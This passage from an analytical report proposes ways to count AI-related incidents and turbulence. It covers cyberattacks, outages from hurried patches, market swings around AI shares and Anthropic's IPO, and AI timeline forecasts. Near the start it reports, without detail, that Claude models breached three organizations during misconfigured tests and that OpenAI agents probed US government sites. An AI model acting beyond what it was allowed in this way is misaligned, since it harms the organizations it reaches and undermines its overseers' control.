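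Anthropic had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models breached the organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these three cases on 30 July and a fourth in September. That month, the Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

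These cases hardly affect a yearly total, because a register would count the attack on Hugging Face once whether 7 or 700 agents took part. But some came to light only months later, so a count for 2026 made in January 2027 could easily miss other cases.

### AI-assisted attacks in the autumn

On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Software makers were fixing many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

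By the end of the month, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) quotes it as saying that attackers were misusing agent software originally built to test defences. Some services went down and some systems were breached. The attackers used familiar weaknesses, but AI let them work faster, more persistently and at low cost. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC also said that weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes.

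A marked rise is hard to compare with 2027–2031 unless the agency also publishes monthly counts. The Swiss cyber agency did give numbers, but they were small. On 26 November it said AI agents had been used in five attacks within a few days, four of them successful, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure. Two of those three succeeded, but the agency's director reported no major outages, according to Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* (2026).

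Earlier that week the agency had said that every such attack it knew of had succeeded, and Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) put that success rate in its headline. Within days the rate had fallen to 80 per cent. Neither figure measures how often such attacks succeed, because an organization that repels one may not report it or notice that AI was involved.

Attempts and breaches are also easy to confuse. An FBI warning of 13 November mentioned 2,250 customer systems linked to the software company ConnectWise. InfoCity's *Кибератаки и сбои ноября затронули мировых IT-гигантов* (2026) notes that attackers had tried to log in to these systems but didn't necessarily get into all of them.

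### Britain's count of serious attacks

The NCSC has published a longer series of cyber incidents, graded by severity, whether or not AI played a part. According to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025), a nationally significant incident has a substantial impact on national security, the economy or critical infrastructure. A highly significant one could seriously affect essential services.

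The table combines figures from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents handled | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
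| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in one year and then fell by 61 per cent in the next, although the number of reports rose slightly. It is unclear whether serious attacks became rarer or the agency graded them differently. A forecast extrapolated from the 2025 figures would have been badly wrong. The autumn rise doesn't appear in the table because the reporting year ended on 31 August.

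A survey can count attacks that victims did not report to an agency. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of British businesses had a breach or attack in 2025–26, about the same as the year before and down from 50 per cent in 2023–24. But the proportion that lost revenue or share value because of one rose from 2 to 5 per cent in a year.

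None of the AI use that the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). So far, AI seems mostly to have made old kinds of attack easier to carry out. That could still overwhelm defenders who relied on attackers not having the time to try every possible way in.

### Outages caused by repairs

Several large services failed within a few days in November 2026, and most of the failures were apparently not attacks. Microsoft 365 users had trouble with their email for almost a day on 12 and 13 November. A network change had exposed a defect in a fix that Microsoft began rolling out over the summer, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*

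Also on 13 November, a network fault led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours. Three days later, a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, and a technical fault disrupted United Airlines flights.

Cybersecurity experts and US officials thought hurried security fixes were probably a major factor in recent tech outages, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Researchers use AI to find software flaws, which companies must then fix before attackers exploit them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Companies can install emergency fixes in core systems within hours, often without full testing. But the causes of several outages remained uncertain, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,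 told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) cites a count of 100,000 software flaws made public in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about one in 73. Companies could avoid many risky repairs by fixing only the flaws attackers use, but nobody knows in advance which ones those will be.

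Software repairs have caused large outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. AI may make such accidents more frequent by exposing flaws faster than people can carefully repair them, even if no AI system malfunctions or attacks anyone.

Real attacks also occurred that week. InfoCity reports that Japan's research institute RIKEN shut down its Fugaku supercomputer after intruders had been active in its systems for several days. Malicious code spread through a single supplier, Optimizely, to the websites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and HSBC.

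Researchers should therefore record attacks, failed repairs and ordinary faults separately, and mark a case "unknown" until someone establishes the cause. Counting all the November events as AI-assisted attacks would greatly inflate the total, but leaving out failed repairs could hide one of AI's main effects on daily life.

### Bridgewater's estimate

In November the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates wrote that it was managing money assuming "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year", according to *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). VandeHei and Allen also interviewed more than 50 leaders in government and business, who all expected highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. Some of those leaders, such as the head of the contractor Booz Allen, sell cybersecurity services.

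Bridgewater's figure is an investor's judgement, not a measured frequency. An investor may sensibly prepare for something worse than it expects, because a loss it hasn't prepared for can do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. "Economically destabilizing" would need a definition before anyone could score the forecast. If the same one-in-three chance applied independently in each year from 2027 to 2031, the probability of at least one such attack would be about 87 per cent (1 − (2/3)⁵). A 2027 without such an attack would be weak evidence against the estimate, which implies a two-in-three chance of no attack that year.

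Losses in dollars are easier to check. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts how likely it was that an attack by a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median probability roughly tripled if they assumed that the AI capability to build such worms was widely available. The report stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. The best-known precedent is the NotPetya attack of 2017, which American officials thought had cost about $10 billion worldwide.

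### Comparing two counts

Suppose researchers find 40 incidents in 2022–2026 and 60 in 2027–2031. If incidents occur independently and at the same rate in both periods, each of the 100 is equally likely to fall in either one. A split at least as uneven as 60–40 would then occur slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. A difference of 20 would therefore be only suggestive evidence that the rate had changed.

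A change in reporting could explain the entire increase in recorded incidents. If journalists or editors found 50% more incidents from the same underlying number, the count would rise from 40 to 60 without any increase in harm. To check for this, the same team could search the same news sources, in the same way, for a sample of months from each period. Researchers should also close each year's count exactly twelve months after the year ends, so that late discoveries don't inflate one period more than the other.

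Incidents that share a cause aren't independent, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. If every cause produced two incidents, counts of 40 and 60 would represent only 20 and 30 causes, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20 per cent of the time. With four incidents per cause, the counts would represent 10 and 15 causes, and the probability would be about 42 per cent. A register could record the Optimizely attack as one incident or as 178, so researchers should group incidents by cause before comparing counts.

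Growth in use raises the number of incidents even if AI becomes no more dangerous. The number to expect at an unchanged level of danger is

expected count = baseline count × growth in use × growth in reporting.

If AI use tripled while reporting and the rate of incidents per use stayed the same, 40 incidents would become 120. A count of 60 would instead mean the rate per use had halved.

Incidents in the AI Incident Database increased 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users increased eightfold between November 2023 and October 2025. Incidents per user may therefore already have fallen by about 70 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's user figures have gaps and deepfakes can harm people who don't use AI.

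Hours of work or completed tasks measure the use of agents better than the number of users does, since one researcher can start 1,200 agents for a single test. AI companies have these figures and could publish them every year.

Adjusting incident counts for how much AI is used shows whether AI is becoming safer. The unadjusted count is a better guide to turbulence, because an outage is just as disruptive when millions of other uses go well. Both counts need correcting for differences in reporting and for clusters of related incidents.

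### Counting by severity

Severe incidents are the best basis for comparing the two periods because counts of them depend less on press attention. Journalists are unlikely to miss a day-long outage of bank payments, but they can easily overlook a faked video in Kosovo.

The main problem is that severe incidents are rare. NCSC New Zealand graded 963 of the incidents reported to it in the last quarter of 2025, classing 887 as minor and none in the top two categories. In the next quarter it dealt with three highly significant incidents, the first since 2021/22, according to its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). With numbers this small, researchers would need to combine data from several countries or use a lower severity threshold.

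An incident could count as severe if it interrupted an essential service for at least a million people for four hours, or caused at least $100 million of damage in 2026 prices. The FAA's halt to departures might qualify by cost, but most deepfake scams would not. Researchers should record the hours, people and money involved instead of relying on an agency's labels, because agencies can change how they grade incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository already uses a language model to grade incidents by severity, and those grades could also help if the same version of the model grades both periods.

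At least twice as many severe incidents in 2027–2031 as in 2022–2026 would be a reasonable sign of greater turbulence, after counting incidents with a shared cause as one and correcting for changes in reporting. With a baseline of 15 or more separate causes, chance alone would produce a doubling less than 5 per cent of the time. A count at or below the baseline would be evidence against greater turbulence. To attribute a doubling to AI, investigators would also need to confirm that AI played a role in at least half of the additional cases. Failed repairs of flaws that AI had found would count towards that half.

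The five-year count of serious cyberattacks could double even if the yearly number never rose above its level late in the baseline. Highly significant incidents in Britain rose from 1 to 4, 12 and then 18 a year over the four years to August 2025, according to Advania (2025). If the fifth year added 10, the baseline total would be 45, and five more years at 18 a year would bring 90. That period would be more turbulent than the baseline, but researchers would need the yearly figures to see whether serious attacks were still increasing.

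## When several changes arrive together

On 17 November 2026, investors were worrying about recent outages, upcoming results from the chip maker Nvidia, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that week. UA.News' *Wall Street fear index reaches 27.7 points* reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell to its lowest level since June. Events that coincide like this can do more harm than the same events spread over a year, but separate counts of jobs, laws and incidents would not show that they coincided.

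### Why timing matters

A hospital with ten spare beds can take eight extra patients in March and, after they go home, eight more in June. If all sixteen arrive in the same week, six go without a bed. Officials can run out of time in a similar way. Suppose a government team needs four weeks to bring an emergency under control and can work on only one at a time. Three emergencies in different seasons last four weeks each, a total of 12 weeks. If all three begin together, they last 4, 8 and 12 weeks, a total of 24, because two have to wait.

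One problem can also block the usual remedy for another. After technology shares crashed in 2000, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent during 2001. In late 2026 AI shares were also falling, but the war with Iran was disrupting oil supplies and the Fed was worried about inflation. Traders were almost certain it would raise its rate in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

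In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how small failures spread. He wrote it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, so they cut the flow of cooling water to a reactor that was already losing it. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees and each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely hurts another.

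Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some complex, tightly coupled organizations avoid serious accidents for years through constant training and backup systems. Perrow also gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to refute.

Writers on "polycrisis" apply similar ideas to whole societies. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used the word in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze made it popular in 2022. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways crises become connected. Several systems may suffer the same stress, such as high interest rates. A crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another, as when AI exposes software flaws and hurried repairs then cause outages. Or two crises may make each other worse. If AI shares fall, companies struggle to raise money for data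 centres, so they order fewer chips and the shares fall further. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed polycrisis as "just history happening", much as Mintzberg dismissed talk of turbulence. To answer him, researchers would have to show that crises now coincide more often than before.

### Shocks that cancel out

Shocks that arrive together can also partly offset each other. If two shocks each have a variance of 1, their combined effect has a variance of 2(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. Correlation runs from −1, when the two always move in opposite directions, to +1, when they always move together. The combined variance is 3 when ρ is +0.5 and 1 when ρ is −0.5.

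On 20 November, one of the worst days of the year for AI shares, government bonds rose in value and shares in the food company General Mills gained 3.7 per cent, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*, an Associated Press report. The report also cites a survey that showed consumers in a better mood, partly because petrol had become cheaper. A pension fund that held bonds and food companies as well as chip makers would have lost less than the headlines implied.

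A slowdown in AI investment would put some construction workers out of work, but it would also ease the strain on power grids and give legislators more time to prepare for the next models.

### An index of unusual combinations

In the 1920s the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis devised a way to measure how far one group of human skulls differed from another across several dimensions at once. Kritzman and Li (2010), in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, used the same formula to measure how unusual a set of investment returns is, given their history:

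d = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ),

where y is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their usual values, and Σ is a table recording how much each reading normally varies and how closely the readings move together. The result, d, is a squared distance from normal, adjusted for the usual correlations. Nothing in the formula is specific to finance, so y could as well contain this quarter's job churn, severe incidents and gain in AI capability.

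With only two indicators the formula becomes

d = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²),

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the two indicators exceed their usual values. The table gives the result when both are two standard deviations high. The last column assumes that the indicators follow bell curves.

| Usual correlation | Turbulence index | How often a score this high occurs |
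|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 5.3 | 1 reading in 14 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 reading in 55 |
| −0.5 | 16 | 1 reading in 3,000 |

The same two readings score three times as high when the indicators normally move in opposite directions, because their rising together is then much more unusual. Even small moves can therefore score high if they rarely occur together. On 2 December investors moved money out of technology, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 0.45 per cent while the Dow Jones index rose 0.63 per cent. If the two normally vary by 1.3 and 0.9 per cent a day with a correlation of 0.8, that day scores 2.8. If both had fallen by those amounts, the score would have been 0.6. The score also doesn't distinguish unusually high readings from unusually low ones, so a quarter with remarkably few accidents could score as high as one with remarkably many.

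According to Alpha Architect's (2020) summary of Kritzman and Li's study, risky investments returned much less during turbulent periods, whatever the cause, and turbulence tended to persist. Several bad months in a row are therefore weaker evidence of a turbulent five-year period than the same number spread across it.

If researchers calculate μ and Σ separately for 2022–2026 and 2027–2031, the average score will be the same in both periods, whatever happened, because each period serves as its own standard. They need to score the test period (2027–2031) against the baseline (2022–2026), but this creates a bias towards finding more turbulence. With five indicators and 20 quarterly readings, the baseline would average 4.75 when scored against itself, while a test period in which nothing had changed would average about 7.7. To correct for this, researchers can score each baseline quarter against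 the other 19, which raises the baseline average to about 7.9. Yearly data won't work, because the formula needs more readings than indicators and five years would give only five readings.

### How much one factor explains

The turbulence index can stay low in a crisis that pushes everything in the usual direction, so it needs a second measure alongside it. Kritzman and other colleagues proposed the absorption ratio, which Portfolio Optimizer's *The Absorption Ratio* describes as a measure of market fragility. It is the share of the indicators' total variation that a few common factors can explain. Each factor is a weighted combination of the indicators, with weights chosen to capture as much of that variation as possible.

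Five uncorrelated indicators with equal variances have a ratio of 20 per cent for a single factor. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 60 per cent. In a sample of only 20 quarters, however, five uncorrelated indicators would typically show a ratio of about 35 per cent by chance, so researchers should compare the two periods with each other and not with the theoretical 20 per cent.

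A high absorption ratio means that trouble in one place is likely to spread, but it may not help predict when. Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, studied ten European banks and insurers. A single factor explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in their returns, but the ratio gave no early warning of market turmoil, contrary to the findings of Kritzman and his colleagues. It is therefore safer to use the ratio to describe a past period than to predict turmoil.

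### The money behind AI

AI is most likely to disturb several indicators at once through investment. A column in The National cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $2.7 trillion on AI in 2026, almost 50 per cent more than in 2025. Much of this money passes between a few companies that depend on one another, or are "tightly coupled" in Perrow's terms. For example, CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out over the internet, and Oracle has promised to supply OpenAI with computing power.

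News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover the full commitment, and slightly more than a year's revenue to cover the $70 billion due within twelve months. But its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, and if growth continues for two more years the commitments will look modest, though they will look reckless if it stops.

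The case for a bubble depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for data centres at 5 per cent and repays it in equal yearly instalments over the working life of its chips. If the chips last five years, it must repay about $23 billion a year, on top of what it spends on electricity and staff. At 8 per cent interest, the yearly repayment is $25 billion. If better chips make its own obsolete after three years, the repayment is $37 billion even at 5 per cent. Faster technical progress could therefore ruin companies that own older chips.

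Some lenders were already nervous. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record high. It also cites an estimate from the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

Profits, however, have been real, whereas many of the best-known companies in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s had never made a profit. S&P 500 companies were on course for third-quarter earnings per share nearly 33 per cent higher than a year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Barclays analysts quoted there expect the risks to make AI construction slower and more selective without derailing it.

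The Korea Times commentary *From AI boom to economic bust* is more certain that a crash will come than the evidence allows, but it rightly argues that one would cut retirement savings and consumer confidence, and could cause a recession. Economists often estimate that Americans spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A lasting loss of $10 trillion would therefore reduce annual spending by some $300 billion, or about 1 per cent of the American economy, not counting lost construction work.

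A crash does not require the technology to fail. The Nasdaq lost 78 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of internet users kept growing. American unemployment rose from 3.9 per cent in December 2000 to 6.3 per cent in June 2003, although the attacks of September 2001 also contributed. California's budget suffered because it relied on taxes from capital gains and stock options, which fell by more than half. A similar crash in 2028 could raise unemployment and strain public budgets while cheap, half-empty data centres made AI more affordable. Observers might then blame AI for job losses caused by the fall in investment.

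A shortage of money could also test companies' safety commitments. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its models safe and not to give in to business pressure. That promise will be harder to keep if revenue doesn't cover the company's costs.

### November 2026

The Democrats' victory on 3 November worried investors, because some winning candidates had called for a slowdown in data-centre construction. The Nasdaq fell about 5.5 per cent on 5 November, and The National puts the loss in market value at $2.5 trillion. During that day's trading Nvidia was down 9 per cent and AMD 15 per cent, while Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses outside AI, lost only 2 to 2.5 per cent.

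Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, started trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls this a record, but according to A News, SpaceX's earlier sale raised $86.25 billion when additional shares are included. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price reached $115.10 before closing 17 per cent above the offer price. It fell about 9 per cent the next day.

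That day, 20 November, the Nasdaq lost 5.3 per cent and the S&P 500 lost 3.7 per cent, which left the S&P 500 more than 10 per cent below its 6 October record. Nvidia fell 14 per cent, despite excellent results, after an abrupt change of chief executive. The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff* reports that the main index of chip makers was up 106.6 per cent for the year in mid-June but only 18.7 per cent on 20 November, so it had lost about 43 per cent of its peak value.

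On 23 November Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent in a day and the S&P 500 gained 4.7 per cent, recovering just over half of the previous week's loss. The index ended November only 3 per cent lower than it began, so a comparison of month-end figures would miss most of the disorder. On 4 December it dropped another 1.5 per cent even though more of its shares rose than fell, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026), because losses at a few very large AI companies outweighed gains elsewhere.

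### A shared cause or a shared calendar

Seeing which shares rose and which fell helps to identify the cause. On 5 November, shares in companies that build and equip data centres fell most, which fits the explanation that investors feared limits on construction. On 20 November, shares in the home builder Lennar rose 1 per cent and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell. This suggests that rising interest rates were not the main cause of that day's falls, since they should also have hurt home builders, whose customers borrow.

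On 17 November, however, expected volatility rose more sharply for the S&P 500 than for the Nasdaq 100, so investors seemed to fear trouble at large companies in general. The outages may have contributed.

Other events merely happened in the same weeks. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on the day of the first big fall, but the market had started dropping the day before. Nvidia's change of chief executive was a separate shock to the company with the third-largest influence on the S&P 500. The law set the election date, and Anthropic chose when to sell its shares.

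Several indicators should sometimes be alarming in the same month even without a shared cause. Suppose five indicators are each alarming in one month out of six, independently of one another. Three or more will be alarming together in about 3.5 per cent of months, or roughly two months in five years. One such month is therefore weak evidence that AI is linking the world's troubles. Six or more in 2027–2031 would be harder to dismiss, because chance would produce that many only about 2 per cent of the time. The threshold for "alarming" would need to be set from baseline data, so that each indicator crossed it in one month out of six before 2027.

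### Volatility and policy uncertainty since 2022

The best-known measure of market anxiety is the VIX, calculated from the prices investors pay for options that protect them against swings in the S&P 500. It estimates the standard deviation of the index over the next 30 days, scaled up to a year. Early in November the VIX was 16.61, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.8 per cent for the coming month (16.61/√12). Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18* that it then jumped to 28.18 in one day. It peaked at a close of 35.89, or about 10.4 per cent for a month, and had fallen to 23.81 by 27 November, according to Duprey (2026) in *Cboe Volatility Index (VIX) Drops 34% in a Week*.

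The table sets this peak beside those of the other baseline years.

| Year | Highest daily close of the VIX | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36.45 | War in Ukraine and rising interest rates |
| 2023 | 26.52 | Failure of Silicon Valley Bank |
| 2024 | 38.57 | Sudden rise of the yen, which hurt investors who had borrowed in it |
| 2025 | 52.33 | American tariffs |
| 2026, to early December | 35.89 | Fall in AI shares |

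AI was the main trigger of the year's worst day only in 2026, and that day was milder than the worst of 2022, 2024 or 2025. The number of months with at least one VIX close above 30 is a steadier measure than a single peak. There were eight such months in 2022, all before the release of ChatGPT, none in 2023, and one each in 2024 and 2025. Market turbulence in 2022–2026 was therefore concentrated in the first year and had little to do with AI. For 2027–2031 to be more turbulent on this measure, AI would have to unsettle markets far more often than it has so far, unless wars or inflation did so instead.

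Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis measure political uncertainty by counting articles in ten large American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and government policy together. During the tariff announcements of spring 2025, their index reached levels comparable with those of the pandemic. Like the AI incident registers, the index depends on what journalists choose to cover, and it can differ from investors' expectations. In November 2017, the VIX closed at a record low of 9.14 while newspapers were still reporting plenty of uncertainty about American policy. A sustained rise in both measures at once in 2027–2031 would be better evidence of general turbulence than a rise in either alone.

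## What forecasters expect, and how far they have missed

The VIX is a kind of forecast, but it covers only share prices over the next 30 days. Forecasts about AI cover much longer periods and differ much more. In November 2026, one group expected AI to be able to replace a laboratory's human researchers during 2027, whereas the experts on a large panel had expected AI to outperform most professionals from around 2050.

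### Dates from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company would rather rely on such AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

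The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

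Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it. In July 2026, its users' median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI was August 2028. Such a system must pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That system must also assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it.

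| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
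| Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Expert panel | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Definitions explain some of these differences, but not the largest one. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project defines white-collar AI as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is at least about as hard, yet the group gives it roughly even odds within fourteen months. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the institute ran its survey in April and May, before METR assessed Anthropic. The rest seems to be real disagreement about how soon AI will speed up its own development.

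The International AI Safety Report says progress by 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. It gives no date. Governments can use this range for planning, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

In August the group forecast an easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is AI so useful for coding that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The simplest method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1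 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling every three and a half months, a rate the group had derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in November 2027.

The group combines this method with two others, one based on METR's time horizon and the other on AI companies' revenue. The table shows how the resulting median dates for an automated coder changed during 2026. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

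| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's forecast date moved about two years closer in seven months, after earlier moving later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

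Forecasters who have used all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The group moved its dates earlier in April, August and November, which could mean that it was reacting too slowly to new evidence. But if each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

The medians also leave out most of the uncertainty. In August Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

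METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November update. Lifland and his colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Their existing model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI's contribution had reached that level by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that ruled out many of the fastest-growing futures.

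Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them depend on data or self-reports from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. The filtering keeps only a small minority of simulated futures, which may be a poor guide to what comes next if the model was wrong about why progress would speed up. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but found no firm answer. They also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

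### Forecasts with conditions

If laboratories slow down substantially, the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates will no longer apply and should not be counted as wrong. Making a forecast conditional in this way is legitimate, but someone has to decide what counts as substantial. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company's delays would explain a miss of several years, but a 90-day wait after every new model might. The group could avoid an argument in 2028 by specifying now how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

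A forecast's condition is easier to check when it refers to a test result. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters a list of hypothetical results. For example, the participants estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Their forecasts of the consequences can be checked only if AI meets that condition.

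In its best-known forecast, which was unconditional, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a more precise, testable prediction and argued that it was unlikely to come true. The dispute should be settled early in the test period.

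### Expected harms and scenarios

Forecasts of AI capability don't measure how much disruption will follow. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts to rate 24 AI risks by the likelihood and severity of harm between 2025 and 2030. According to MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The experts thought the information, national security and finance sectors were the most vulnerable.

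A ranking like this helps people decide what to prepare for. It doesn't show whether harm will increase, because the same risk could rank first in a calm period or a disastrous one. The period the experts considered also overlaps the 2022–2026 baseline by two years.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead wrote five scenarios in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many control the best systems.

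In the Plateau scenario, good training data run short and progress has nearly stalled by late 2026. The leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In the first ending, the results are disappointing, AI shares crash, and the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards in December 2027. Automated attacks then overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

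So the same starting point leads to a fairly calm 2028 or a very turbulent one. The stall didn't happen on schedule, since Epoch's capability index was still rising in September 2026. The think tank presents its scenarios as plausible paths for testing policies and doesn't call any of them the most likely, so the missed stall is not a failed forecast. Its claim that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" is closer to a forecast, though it has no probability or measure of disruption attached.

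### The survey that asks about turbulence

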